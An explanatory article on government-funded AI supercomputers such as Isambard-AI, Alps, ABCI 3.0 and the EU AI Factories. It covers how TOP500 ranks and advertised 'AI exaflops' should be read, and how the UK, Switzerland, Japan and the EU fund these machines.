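# Government AI supercomputers on the TOP500 list: Isambard-AI, Alps, ABCI and the European AI Factories

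## What a TOP500 place measures, and what it says about an AI machine

A supercomputer consists of thousands of processors joined by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. Several governments have paid for supercomputers that they built for artificial intelligence (AI) research or now promote for it. The UK has Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. Switzerland has Alps, at its national supercomputing centre, and Japan has ABCI 3.0, which belongs to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). The European Union backs a larger group through its AI Factories, centres that pair a supercomputer with support for companies and researchers. The fastest of that group is JUPITER, in Germany. These machines are all on the TOP500, which ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers among those whose operators submit results. The list has appeared twice a year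 since 1993, and the 68th edition came out on 16 November 2026.

Governments, universities and suppliers like to quote TOP500 ranks because a rank is short and sounds like a measure of national strength. NVIDIA makes Isambard-AI's main chips, and its announcement of the machine's opening in July 2025, *Isambard-AI, the UK’s Most Powerful AI Supercomputer, Goes Live*, gave the expected 11th place near the top and went on to argue that a country must lead in computing to lead in AI. The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here’s how it ranks globally* (2025) introduced the machine as "the 11th most powerful in the world". University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* describes the TOP500 as a league table of private and public computing. These descriptions go further than the list can support, partly because of the test it uses and partly because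 owners choose whether to take that test.

### How an operator earns a place

The ranking is based on one program, High Performance Linpack (HPL), which times how long a machine takes to solve a very large system of linear equations. HPL grew out of LINPACK, a library of Fortran routines. The original test, which *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) calls "in some sense, an accident", began as an appendix to the library's 1979 user guide. The appendix listed timings for a problem of 100 equations so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. Operators now choose the number of equations, n, and make it large because a bigger problem keeps the processors busy and gives a better score.

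HPL fills an n-by-n table with random coefficients and factors it into two triangular tables, a procedure that mathematicians call LU factorisation. Along the way it swaps rows so that it never divides by a tiny number and ruins the accuracy of the answer ("partial pivoting"). Once the tables are triangular the rest is easy, since one row contains a single unknown, the next row adds only one more, and so on. Nearly all the work lies in the factoring. Dongarra and colleagues give the number of additions and multiplications as

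2/3 n³ + 2n²

The operator divides this count by the run time in seconds to get the machine's speed in operations per second. The speed reported to TOP500 is called Rmax, and it alone determines the rank. Each entry also lists Rpeak, the theoretical speed the hardware would reach if all its arithmetic units did useful work on every clock cycle.

For example, TOP500 lists Isambard-AI's main system with an n of 10,399,744, an Rmax of 216.5 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second) and an Rpeak of 278.58. The 2/3 n³ term comes to about 7.5 × 10²⁰ operations, while the 2n² term, at roughly 2 × 10¹⁴, is too small to matter. At 216.5 petaflop/s, the calculation takes 3,464 seconds, just under 58 minutes. *Isambard AI*, by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, reports a run time of 58 minutes, so the published figures are consistent. The table of coefficients alone filled some 865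 terabytes, about three quarters of the memory in the nodes (individual servers) used for the run. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* suggests a similar share, 80%, as a rule of thumb.

TOP500's rules require every entrant to use LU factorisation with partial pivoting, in full 64-bit arithmetic. The rules prohibit Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the formula assumes. They also prohibit solving the system approximately and then refining the answer, and emulating 64-bit arithmetic with integers. TOP500 contacts the sites behind a random sample of entries to confirm the details, and it can exclude a machine assembled only to win a place. However, an operator may submit a run on part of a machine. ABCI 3.0's ranked result came from 416 of its 766 nodes, as Lockwood points out in *ABCI 3.0*.

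### Why a 64-bit test is an imperfect guide to AI

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits give more accurate digits. The 64-bit format, FP64, keeps about 16 decimal digits, which a climate or engineering simulation may well need because small errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so developers mostly train them with 16 bits or fewer, which the hardware processes much faster. Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER all use the GH200, a module that joins an ordinary processor to a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. For one GH200, NVIDIA lists a peak of 67 teraflop/s (thousandths of a petaflop/s) at FP64, 990 at FP16 and 1,979 at FP8. *Computing Resource*, from the operators of ABCI 3.0, describes half precision (16 bits) as "required for AI machine learning" and double precision (64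 bits) as required for scientific computation.

HPL is still somewhat informative about AI machines. Both HPL and AI training spend much of their time multiplying matrices, and between machines with the same generation of GPU, 64-bit and 16-bit speeds rise together. Lockwood's figures work out at 43.0 teraflop/s per GPU for Isambard-AI and 43.6 for ABCI 3.0, so for machines this similar, Rmax is roughly proportional to the number of GPUs used in the run. The relationship between HPL and AI speed doesn't hold across different chips. LineShine, the Shenzhen system that leads the list, has no GPUs (Cozma, 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*), and nobody can work out from its HPL score how fast it would train a language model.

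Training also needs more than arithmetic. *Isambard-AI*, by McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, describes what the Bristol team looked for. Large language models need a lot of fast memory, and a fast network because a large model is spread across many GPUs that must keep exchanging results. The storage has to supply datasets quickly and save checkpoints, the copies from which a training run can restart. The team judged that the shared file system of a conventional supercomputer would not be enough by itself, and bought two different flash storage systems. HPL tests the memory and network to some extent but hardly tests the storage.

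Linpack also gives unusually favorable results. TOP500 has conceded that no realistic application gets closer to a machine's theoretical peak, but has defended Linpack as the only benchmark with results for practically every system. Results can be very different on another benchmark.

The HPCG test works on tables made up mostly of zeros, so it spends far more of its time waiting for memory than HPL does. In the published HPCG results, Alps reaches 0.6% of its peak and ABCI 3.0 reaches 1.3%. Alps has three times ABCI 3.0's Rmax but only one and a half times its HPCG score, which shows that a lead on HPL can halve when the work changes. These ratios do not carry over to training a model, because HPCG imitates physical simulation.

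HPL-MxP is closer to AI work. Unlike HPL, it lets the machine solve the equations mostly in low precision and then refine the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one. AIST's *ABCI 3.0* reports that the machine reached 2.363 exaflop/s on this test (an exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s), about 16 times its Rmax. That result put ABCI 3.0 fourth on the HPL-MxP ranking in June 2025, when it was 15th on the TOP500. But the test is still a linear algebra problem, so the machine doesn't have to read a dataset or save a model.

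The Green500 ranks TOP500 systems by energy efficiency, measured in billions of operations per second per watt. In its announcement, NVIDIA said Isambard-AI was fourth in the world for efficiency, but the June 2026 ranking gives that place to Isambard-AI phase 1, a small system of 168 GPUs that Bristol installed before the main one. The main system's entry has no power measurement. Phase 1's efficiency figure comes from a separate run that the operators tuned to save power. TOP500 lists that run at 5.67 petaflop/s and 82.4 kilowatts, compared with 7.42 petaflop/s and 117 kilowatts for the run that sets phase 1's speed ranking.

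### What "AI exaflops" are

In its announcement, NVIDIA also promised "21 exaflops of AI performance" from Isambard-AI, whose Rmax is 0.2165 exaflop/s. The advertised number is in a different unit from Rmax. If it were an Rmax, it would exceed the combined total for all 500 machines on the November 2026 list, which is 19.57 exaflop/s according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). The GH200 data sheet is enough to reconstruct the 21-exaflop figure.

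McIntosh-Smith and colleagues state that the 21 exaflops refer to 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's highest 8-bit figure for one GH200 is 3,958 teraflop/s, with an asterisk that leads to the words "with sparsity". Sparsity here means that developers have set two of every four neighbouring weights in a neural network to zero, in a regular pattern that lets the GPU skip them. The feature doubles the speed of the GPU's matrix units, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper GH100 GPU Official* explains, but only for a network with that pattern, and ordinary training does not produce one. Isambard-AI has 5,448 of these modules:

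5,448 × 3.958 petaflop/s = 21,563 petaflop/s, or about 21.6 exaflop/s

The figure in the slogan is a sum of theoretical peaks at the lowest precision on the spec sheet, and it includes operations on zeros that the GPU skips. It is about a hundred times Rmax. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2, and the step from 64 bits to 8 for a factor of nearly 30. The remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from comparing a theoretical peak for 5,448 modules with a real run on 5,040.

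ABCI 3.0's advertised 6.22 exaflops is much lower than this, but AIST gives the figure at FP16 and without sparsity. The Next Platform's *AIST Taps HPE And Nvidia For Next Gen AI Cloud Machine* (2024) remarks on this choice, "since vendors always quote the largest numbers they can". The machine has 6,128 H200 GPUs, for which NVIDIA (2023) gives the same peak speeds as for the GPU in a GH200, so both machines' figures can be converted to the same precision by multiplication alone. At FP16 the GPUs supply 6.07 of the 6.22 exaflops, and the rest appears to come from the CPUs.

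| Exaflop/s (peaks count GPUs only) | Isambard-AI | ABCI 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 21 | 6.22 |
| FP8 peak with sparsity | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| FP8 peak without sparsity | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| FP16 peak without sparsity | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| FP64 peak | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Rmax (measured) | 0.2165 | 0.1451 |

ABCI 3.0 is about 12% ahead of Isambard-AI on every like-for-like measure of peak speed because it has more GPUs. But its advertised figure is less than a third of Isambard-AI's, and its Rmax is a third lower because the test ran on just over half its nodes. Comparing the two machines by advertised figure or TOP500 rank therefore gives the wrong order for peak speed.

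### Missing machines and moving ranks

Entering the TOP500 is voluntary, and many operators stay away. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* singles out China's national laboratories and adds that absent sites may well run HPL privately while testing a new machine. LineShine shows how much the list can miss. It first appeared in June 2026, in first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, more than 20% ahead of the American system El Capitan, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). In the November edition, China has 18 systems and the United States 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). These counts include only submitted systems, so they are poor evidence of how much computing either country owns.

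Some companies also enter their machines. In June 2026 the Italian oil company Eni held sixth place and the cloud provider Nebius was 15th. But many of the large clusters that AI companies use to train their models are not on the list, so a machine ranked 11th is 11th only among those whose owners entered them.

A machine's rank can also fall without any change to the machine. Alps ranked eighth in November 2025 (TOP500, 2025) and tenth the following June, with an Rmax of 434.9 petaflop/s both times, because LineShine and a new Eni machine had entered the list above it.

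The November 2026 edition brought few such changes. Only 27 of its 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". A year earlier there were 45, and The Next Platform considered that list weak. The top ten did not change. The fastest new system, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflop/s and pushed down the machines below it. The minimum speed for a place on the list continued to rise, reaching 2.857 petaflop/s, 7.3% more than in June.

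ServerNews takes the low turnover as a sign that the supercomputer market has matured. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) instead links it to AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware. If Shilov is right, a public machine may hold its rank more easily while falling behind clusters that never appear on the list.

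## How Isambard-AI, Alps and ABCI 3.0 are built, and how each earned its rank

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built all three machines, and all three do most of their arithmetic on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. Their order on the TOP500 therefore depends mostly on how many GPUs each machine used in its HPL test.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI stands in a car park at the National Composites Centre, on the edge of Bristol. In July 2023 the British government wanted a site that could house a large AI machine within 12 months, and the University of Bristol was already preparing this one for a smaller supercomputer, Isambard 3. The university proposed 3,000 GPUs. According to McIntosh-Smith and colleagues, the government then asked for a machine as large as the site's 5 MW power supply allowed. HPE won the contract in mid-October and fitted 5,448 GH200 modules within that limit.

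The Isambard-AI team used modular data centres because they are quick to build. They arrive by truck as prefabricated sections with their own power and cooling equipment. Phase 1 is a single cabinet of 168 GH200s that shares one of these buildings with Isambard 3. The sections reached Bristol on 11 March 2024, workers assembled them in 24 hours, and by 26 March the team had switched on the cabinet and repeated the factory's HPL test. Phase 2 has the other 5,280 GH200s, in 12 larger cabinets. The team hoped to have the whole machine running within a year of the contract, but it opened in July 2025, 21 months after the contract.

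Each node holds four GH200s, and HPE's Slingshot 11 network connects the nodes. Data travels a shorter distance between the processor and GPU in a GH200 than in a server with separate chips, and moving it takes less energy. Each GPU gives off more than 500 watts of heat, and the team had only about 550 square metres for more than 5,000 of them plus transformers and chillers, so they used liquid to cool the GPU cabinets directly. They aimed for the whole site to draw less than 1.1 times the power of the computers alone.

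The machine has 20 pebibytes of flash storage in an HPE ClusterStor system, which supplies data for training runs, and 3.5 pebibytes in a system from VAST. (A pebibyte is about 1.13 petabytes.) The team wanted the VAST system to keep users with medical or commercial data separate from everyone else.

### Alps

Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, uses the same HPE node design and network as Isambard-AI but has 10,752 GH200s, nearly twice as many. Water from Lake Lugano cools it. CSCS inaugurated the machine in September 2024, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*.

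Bristol designed its machine for AI, whereas CSCS also has to serve physicists, chemists, climate modellers and the national weather service. A weather service must deliver forecasts on time every day, so it needs software that doesn't change unexpectedly, while AI researchers want new versions of their tools soon after release. On a conventional supercomputer, everyone shares one job queue and one set of system software, so an upgrade for one group can break another group's work.

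CSCS avoids this by dividing Alps into virtual clusters, or vClusters. Staff assign a set of nodes to each vCluster, give it its own login point, job queue, software and access to storage, and configure the network to keep its traffic separate. Each vCluster looks to its users like a separate supercomputer. General science runs on a vCluster called Daint, machine learning on Clariden, and climate and weather research on Santis. Staff can move nodes between vClusters by changing the configuration, without recabling.

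The TOP500 entry describes Alps at a size that few of its users ever work with. Alps recorded its first result in June 2024, while it was still being installed, when 6,400 GH200 modules reached 270 petaflop/s and took sixth place. By November 2024, CSCS had rerun the test on 10,400 modules and reached 434.9 petaflop/s, but Alps dropped to seventh because El Capitan and an Eni machine had entered the list above it.

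### ABCI 3.0 and its predecessors

AIST has run machines called ABCI (AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure) since 2018, following a prototype with 400 GPUs. The first ABCI had 4,352 NVIDIA V100 GPUs and entered the TOP500 in fifth place in June 2018 with 19.88 petaflop/s. In 2021 AIST added 960 newer A100s and called the combination ABCI 2.0, which TOP500 lists at 22.2 petaflop/s. The upgrade raised the theoretical peak by two thirds but the HPL result by only 12%. A likely reason is that HPL normally gives each GPU an equal share of the work, so the faster GPUs wait for the slower ones.

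ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200 GPUs in 766 nodes, only 15% more GPUs than ABCI 2.0. Its 16-bit peak is more than seven times as high and its Rmax is six and a half times as high, so nearly all of the improvement came from better chips. Each node is an HPE Cray XD670 server with eight H200s and two 48-core Intel processors. The H200 has 141 GB of fast memory, compared with 96 GB on Isambard-AI's GH200s. The extra memory helps with large models but does little for an HPL score.

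The nodes communicate over an InfiniBand network made by NVIDIA. Each node has eight 200-gigabit connections, one per GPU, and AIST designed the network so that any half of the machine can exchange data with the other half at full speed. A separate InfiniBand network connects the nodes to 75 petabytes of storage, which uses a cheap type of flash that stores four bits per cell. AIST can divide a node among several users, each with as little as one GPU and eight CPU cores.

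The machine is in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, in the data centre that AIST built for the first ABCI. AIST upgraded the building to 6 MW of electrical capacity and 5.2 MW of cooling for the new machine. It began to open the machine in stages in November 2024 and planned full operation for January 2025.

### Positions from June 2025 to November 2026

The table also covers four machines in the EU's programme and Dawn, a British system at Cambridge with about 1,000 Intel GPUs. "Booster" is the GPU section of JUPITER, and "ACC" is the GPU section of MareNostrum 5. The June 2026 data come from the full list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026).

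| System | Rmax (petaflop/s) | June 2025 | Nov. 2025 | June 2026 | Nov. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 793.4, then 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 434.9 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| LUMI (Finland) | 379.7 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 241.2 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Isambard-AI phase 2 (UK) | 216.5 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| MareNostrum 5 ACC (Spain) | 175.3 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 17 or 18 |
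| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 145.1 | 15 | 16 | 19 | 20 or 21 |
| Dawn (UK) | 19.46 | below 50 | below 50 | 105–121 | 111–127 |

JUPITER is the only machine in the table whose Rmax changed over the period. It entered the list while still incomplete, and its operators submitted a new result of exactly one exaflop/s in November 2025, as *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025) reports. The new result was a quarter higher than the earlier one, but JUPITER stayed in fourth place. ABCI 3.0 fell to 16th on the same list, according to Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2025), because ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 had overtaken it.

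Some of the November 2026 positions are inferences. Two new machines, HANGANG and Lux, entered above ABCI 3.0, which would move it from 19th to 21st. *E级超算比拼回归“价值”本位* (冀, 2026) also lists Horizon, a Texas machine that was outside the top 38 in June, in 24th place. All three joined the group above 100 petaflop/s, yet ServerNews reports that the group grew by only two, from 25 systems to 27. One system must therefore have left the group, and if it had ranked above ABCI 3.0, then ABCI 3.0 is 20th. The same uncertainty affects MareNostrum 5.

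The range given for Dawn's rank is based on the assumption that its speed is still the 19.46 petaflop/s with which it entered the list in 41st place in November 2023. OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) lists a machine with 20.48 petaflop/s at 110th and one with 17.93 petaflop/s at 128th, so Dawn would rank between them. The first ABCI ranked fifth in 2018 with nearly the same speed.

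HANGANG and Lux, both public machines, also pushed Isambard-AI from 13th to 15th. HANGANG belongs to the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information (KISTI), which launched it in Daejeon on 2 November 2026, two weeks before the list came out. It uses the same HPE node design as Isambard-AI and has 8,496 GPUs, according to 서울신문's *GPU 8400장 탑재 슈퍼컴 ‘한강’ 본격 가동… K문샷 돕는다* (2026). It therefore overtook Isambard-AI with 56% more of essentially the same hardware. The figure in the headline of Telecompaper's *South Korea launches 614-petaflop national supercomputer* is the theoretical 64-bit peak, not the Rmax.

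Lux, in 14th place, is a US Department of Energy machine with AMD processors and AMD MI355X GPUs. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes it as the first of two systems that AMD is developing with the department. Its rank implies an Rmax between Isambard-AI's 216.5 petaflop/s and Leonardo's 241.2.

### Why ABCI 3.0 ranks below a machine with fewer GPUs

ABCI 3.0 has 680 more GPUs than Isambard-AI but ranks several places lower because AIST ran the HPL benchmark on only part of it. The "cores" column of the TOP500 list shows how much of each machine ran the benchmark.

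For a machine with GPUs, this column adds together two unlike things: the cores of the ordinary processors and the larger blocks into which NVIDIA divides a GPU, called streaming multiprocessors. A GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 of these blocks, so it counts as 204 "cores". Isambard-AI phase 2 has 1,028,160 on the list:

1,028,160 ÷ 204 = 5,040 modules

That is 95% of phase 2. An ABCI 3.0 node has two 48-core processors and eight GPUs with 132 blocks each, which makes 96 + 1,056 = 1,152 "cores". The list gives the machine 479,232:

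479,232 ÷ 1,152 = 416 nodes, or 3,328 GPUs

Only 54% of ABCI 3.0's GPUs took part.

If every GPU had run at the average speed in its machine's test, the results would have been:

Isambard-AI, both phases: 5,448 × 43.0 teraflop/s ≈ 234 petaflop/s

ABCI 3.0: 6,128 × 43.6 teraflop/s ≈ 267 petaflop/s

ABCI 3.0 would then have ranked 10th in June 2025, ahead of Leonardo, and Isambard-AI would have ranked 12th. On the November 2026 list, ABCI 3.0 would be 13th, just behind HANGANG, and Isambard-AI would be 15th or 16th, depending on Lux's exact speed.

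These estimates assume linear scaling, meaning that doubling the number of GPUs doubles the speed. HPL usually loses a little efficiency as a machine grows, because more parts have to exchange data. The loss is hard to see in GH200 machines, where Rmax per module is 44.2 teraflop/s for the 168 modules in Isambard-AI phase 1, 41.8 for the 10,400 that Alps used and 42.5 for JUPITER's 23,536. The best comparison for ABCI 3.0 is Nebius's ISEG2, which also has eight H200s in each node and reached 40.5 teraflop/s per GPU on 4,992 GPUs. At that lower rate, all of ABCI 3.0 would still reach about 248 petaflop/s, so the change of order does not depend on perfect scaling.

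Electricity is a more serious obstacle. The 416 nodes drew 3,596 kilowatts during the test, or about 8.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, all 766 nodes would need roughly 6.6 MW, more than the 6 MW that AIST gave as the building's capacity in 2024 and well above its 5.2 MW of cooling. The cooling would support about 600 nodes, which would score around 210 petaflop/s, slightly below Isambard-AI's actual result. AIST could presumably run more nodes at a lower clock speed, but each GPU would then be slower. The 267 petaflop/s is therefore a fair estimate of what the hardware could do, but perhaps more than AIST could achieve at Kashiwa. The power limit may also be why the official run was so small.

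### Places on the other rankings

Phase 1 of Isambard-AI, which has 3% of the machine's GPUs, owes its fourth place on the Green500 partly to its small size. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) notes that small systems have an advantage over larger ones with identical technology. Phase 1 reached 68.8 gigaflop/s per watt in the run that its operators tuned for efficiency and about 63 in its fastest run. Alps, which uses the same modules, reached 61, and ABCI 3.0 reached 40. At Alps's efficiency, phase 2 would have drawn about 3.5 MW during its HPL test, well within Bristol's limit.

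By November 2025, JUPITER had taken ABCI 3.0's fourth place on the lower-precision HPL-MxP test, and CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, was fifth with 3.3 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as Jupiter Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System*. That is 40% more than ABCI 3.0 had reached. On the main list that month, CHIE-4 was one place below ABCI 3.0, with 135.4 petaflop/s. CHIE-4 uses NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, which are much faster than ABCI 3.0's H200s at low precision but no faster at 64 bits, so its TOP500 rank does not reflect most of the newer chips' improvement.

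## How governments plan and pay for these machines

HPE supplied very similar hardware for Isambard-AI in Bristol and Alps in Lugano, but the buyers wanted it for different reasons and paid from different kinds of budget. In Britain, a government department runs the programme and chooses the hosts. Switzerland's federal universities bought Alps with research money. Japan's economy ministry treats computing as industrial policy, and the EU shares the cost of each machine with national governments.

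### The UK

In March 2023 the British government announced £900 million for computing. Part of it was for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of AI machines that researchers and companies can use for free. That September it confirmed that Bristol would host the main machine, Isambard-AI. The University of Bristol's *Bristol Centre for Supercomputing* puts the government's investment in the machine at £225 million.

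Published totals for AIRR's first stage differ. In November 2023 ministers said they were tripling its budget from £100 million to £300 million. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) gives £250 million for the stage that produced Isambard-AI and Dawn, which would leave about £25 million for Dawn after Isambard-AI. Ministers announced the higher figure before Bristol had built any of Isambard-AI, so £250 million is probably closer to what the two machines cost.

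Labour won the July 2024 election and within weeks shelved Conservative promises of £500 million to expand AIRR and £800 million for a very large machine in Edinburgh. Labour said the Conservatives had never set the money aside, a claim that led to what Salmon calls "protracted arguments".

A year later the same government revived much of the plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then in charge of AIRR, promised up to £2 billion by 2030 in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). More than £1 billion of this was for AIRR and up to £750 million was for Edinburgh. In the foreword, the technology secretary argued that countries with the best computing infrastructure "will shape the future of AI, not just consume it".

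The roadmap's headline target is to raise AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. The starting figure is Isambard-AI's advertised 8-bit peak. To illustrate that figure, DSIT calculates that a billion people each doing one sum a second would need 665 years to match one second of AIRR's work. At Isambard-AI's measured 64-bit speed, the answer would be just under seven years. Reaching 420 AI exaflops would take about 106,000 of the modules used in Isambard-AI. Newer GPUs have much higher low-precision ratings, so the government can meet the target with far fewer chips. DSIT's definition of an AI exaflop doesn't specify the precision, so a supplier's 4-bit rating could count towards the target.

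The first new machine after the roadmap was Zenith, at Cambridge, which uses AMD GPUs and officially opened in June 2026. The total investment was £36 million, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) puts AIRR's share at £16 million, and the rest presumably came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The government advertised a sixfold increase in capacity, but that is the increase at Cambridge alone, measured from Dawn.

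AIRR will also rent computing from cloud companies. DSIT estimated that a planned cloud contract, running up to March 2029, would be worth £250 million including tax. One supplier would manage several cloud companies on AIRR's behalf.

Most of the money is for a machine that had no site when ministers announced it in June 2026. It has a budget of £750 million, and if both it and the cloud contract come out of the £1 billion that ministers promised in 2025, they use up nearly all of it. The new machine will combine ordinary AI chips with chips that specialise in inference, which means running a finished model instead of training one. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) divides the budget as follows:

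- £150 million for new kinds of inference chip, which the government commits to buying early
- £250 million for more specialised chips later
- £350 million for chips from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure

DSIT wants a first phase running in early 2028 and the full service in the 2029/30 financial year. It gave potential hosts until 10 August 2026 to express interest. The lead organisation must have run a large national computing service, which Bristol, Cambridge and Edinburgh all have. Finding enough power may be harder, because the first phase needs up to 10 MW, twice the limit at Isambard-AI's site, and the complete machine needs 20 to 30 MW. The secretary of state will make the final choice of host, and the department will control who gets time on the machine.

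DSIT planned to award the £150 million in the summer of 2026, but the contracts came in December. By then the government had reorganised its departments, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced the awards in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, share £146.8 million.

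The £750 million for Edinburgh is separate and pays for the successor to ARCHER2, the national machine for general science. It covers power, buildings and staff as well as hardware, according to *Next National Supercomputing Service* by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. In the roadmap, DSIT planned to have the machine online in 2027, with enough capacity to rank in the top five at the time. That date now looks unrealistic. Before a conference in November 2025, UKRI told suppliers it would "soon" invite bids for the hardware, but later told them to disregard the details. In June 2026, the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* still described the tender as due "soon". The £53.6 million building contract to prepare the computer hall is expected to be completed on 17 December 2027, according to Stotles' *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project*.

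### Switzerland

CSCS announced Alps in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, to replace an older general-purpose machine rather than to carry out an AI policy. The centre belongs to ETH Zurich, part of a group of federal universities and research institutes called the ETH Domain. The Swiss parliament funds the group in four-year periods, and the ETH Board supervises it and distributes the money. Swiss ministers therefore have much less say in how Alps operates than British ministers have over AIRR.

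AI research got its own share of Alps in December 2023, when ETH Zurich and its sister university in Lausanne, EPFL, founded the Swiss AI Initiative. It aims to develop large models in the open, so that researchers, companies and public bodies can inspect and reuse them. The universities said in July 2025 that the initiative had access to more than 20 million GPU-hours a year on Alps, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. That is roughly a fifth of the 94 million GPU-hours the machine's 10,752 GPUs would supply if they ran all year without a break. The ETH Board has also given the initiative funding for 2025 to 2028.

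This arrangement is cheap because the initiative uses a machine that Switzerland was buying anyway. But the initiative can grow only if other users get less time on the machine or CSCS buys more hardware.

### Japan

AIST is a research institute under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The ministry paid for ABCI 3.0 as part of its economic security policy, which aims to keep Japan from depending on foreign suppliers for essential goods and services. METI counts cloud computing among these. In 2024, NVIDIA described ABCI 3.0 as part of a METI initiative worth about $1 billion that also included investment in commercial AI clouds.

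METI gives the cloud companies grants towards the cost of their own GPU clusters. In April 2024 it approved up to ¥72.5 billion for five companies, of which Sakura Internet could receive ¥50.1 billion. A month later it approved up to ¥42.1 billion for SoftBank, the owner of CHIE-4. The grants let METI expand domestic computing without running all of it, but it has less control over these clusters than over a machine at AIST because the companies own them and choose most of their customers.

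In November 2024 the Japanese government announced at least ¥10 trillion of further support for chips and AI through the 2030 financial year. Some of its chip money goes to Rapidus, which is building a factory for advanced chips in Hokkaido. The science ministry is also paying for FugakuNEXT, a national supercomputer with processors from Fujitsu and GPUs from NVIDIA. The research institute RIKEN plans to start it up around 2030.

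### The EU's AI Factories

The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU budget and participating countries. Groups of countries or institutions offer to host an AI Factory. If EuroHPC selects a group, it contributes EU money and the host countries pay the rest. Some factories get a new machine, while others upgrade one or use what they have. All of them also offer start-ups and small companies free help with using the machines.

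By August 2026 there were 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and EuroHPC had signed contracts for six new machines. It had also chosen 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect local companies to a factory's computing and support. Britain has an antenna at Edinburgh, although the country is outside the EU.

The sixth of these machines is LUMI-AI, which will stand beside the existing LUMI in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC signed the €387.8 million contract with Bull, a French manufacturer, on 31 August 2026. The price includes delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, from an EU programme for digital technology, and Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pay the other half. The two sides will divide the computing time in proportion to their investments. EuroHPC will own the machine, according to Techzine's *Bull to build €387.8M LUMI-AI supercomputer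 in Finland*.

CSC, the Finnish host, expects LUMI-AI to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but less than twice its capacity for conventional scientific computing (*Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). If Rmax rises in line with conventional capacity, LUMI-AI would score below 760 petaflop/s, which is less than JUPITER's current result. Its TOP500 rank would therefore be a poor measure of the tenfold increase in AI capacity that the EU is paying for.

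Joint funding slows purchasing. EuroHPC chose Finland as a host in December 2024, invited bids in May 2025 and signed a contract 15 months later. The whole process took about 20 months, roughly as long as Bristol needed to install and open Isambard-AI after signing its contract. Users should get access to the Finnish machine in the second half of 2027. Meanwhile, the LUMI AI Factory has offered services on the older LUMI since April 2025, which is one advantage of attaching a factory to an existing centre.

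The factories vary greatly in size, so their number, 19, is a poor guide to how much computing Europe has. Sweden's factory, Mimer, has a five-year equipment contract worth €30 million, according to digiworld.news' *Bull announces AI infrastructure contract for Mimer AI Factory in Sweden*. That is less than a tenth of the price of LUMI-AI. EuroHPC officials say demand for AI computing already exceeds supply, as Marchandon reported in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*.

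### Gigafactories

The next step is much larger and relies mainly on private money. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited companies to bid for up to seven "AI gigafactories", data centres for training the most advanced models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, put their cost at about €30 billion when EU leaders met in Dublin in November. That is €4.3 billion each, or 11 times the price of LUMI-AI. In 2025 the Commission originally planned for about 100,000 advanced AI chips at each site, whereas JUPITER used fewer than 24,000 to reach one exaflop/s.

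Reports differ on how much the EU is paying for seven planned AI gigafactories. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes €10 billion of EU funding. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the €10 billion includes matching contributions from member states, and that the EU hopes to attract another €20 billion from investors. Alina Maria Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion is committed. These figures are consistent if €1 billion is firm, €10 billion is what the EU expects from all public sources, and €30 billion is the total if investors join in.

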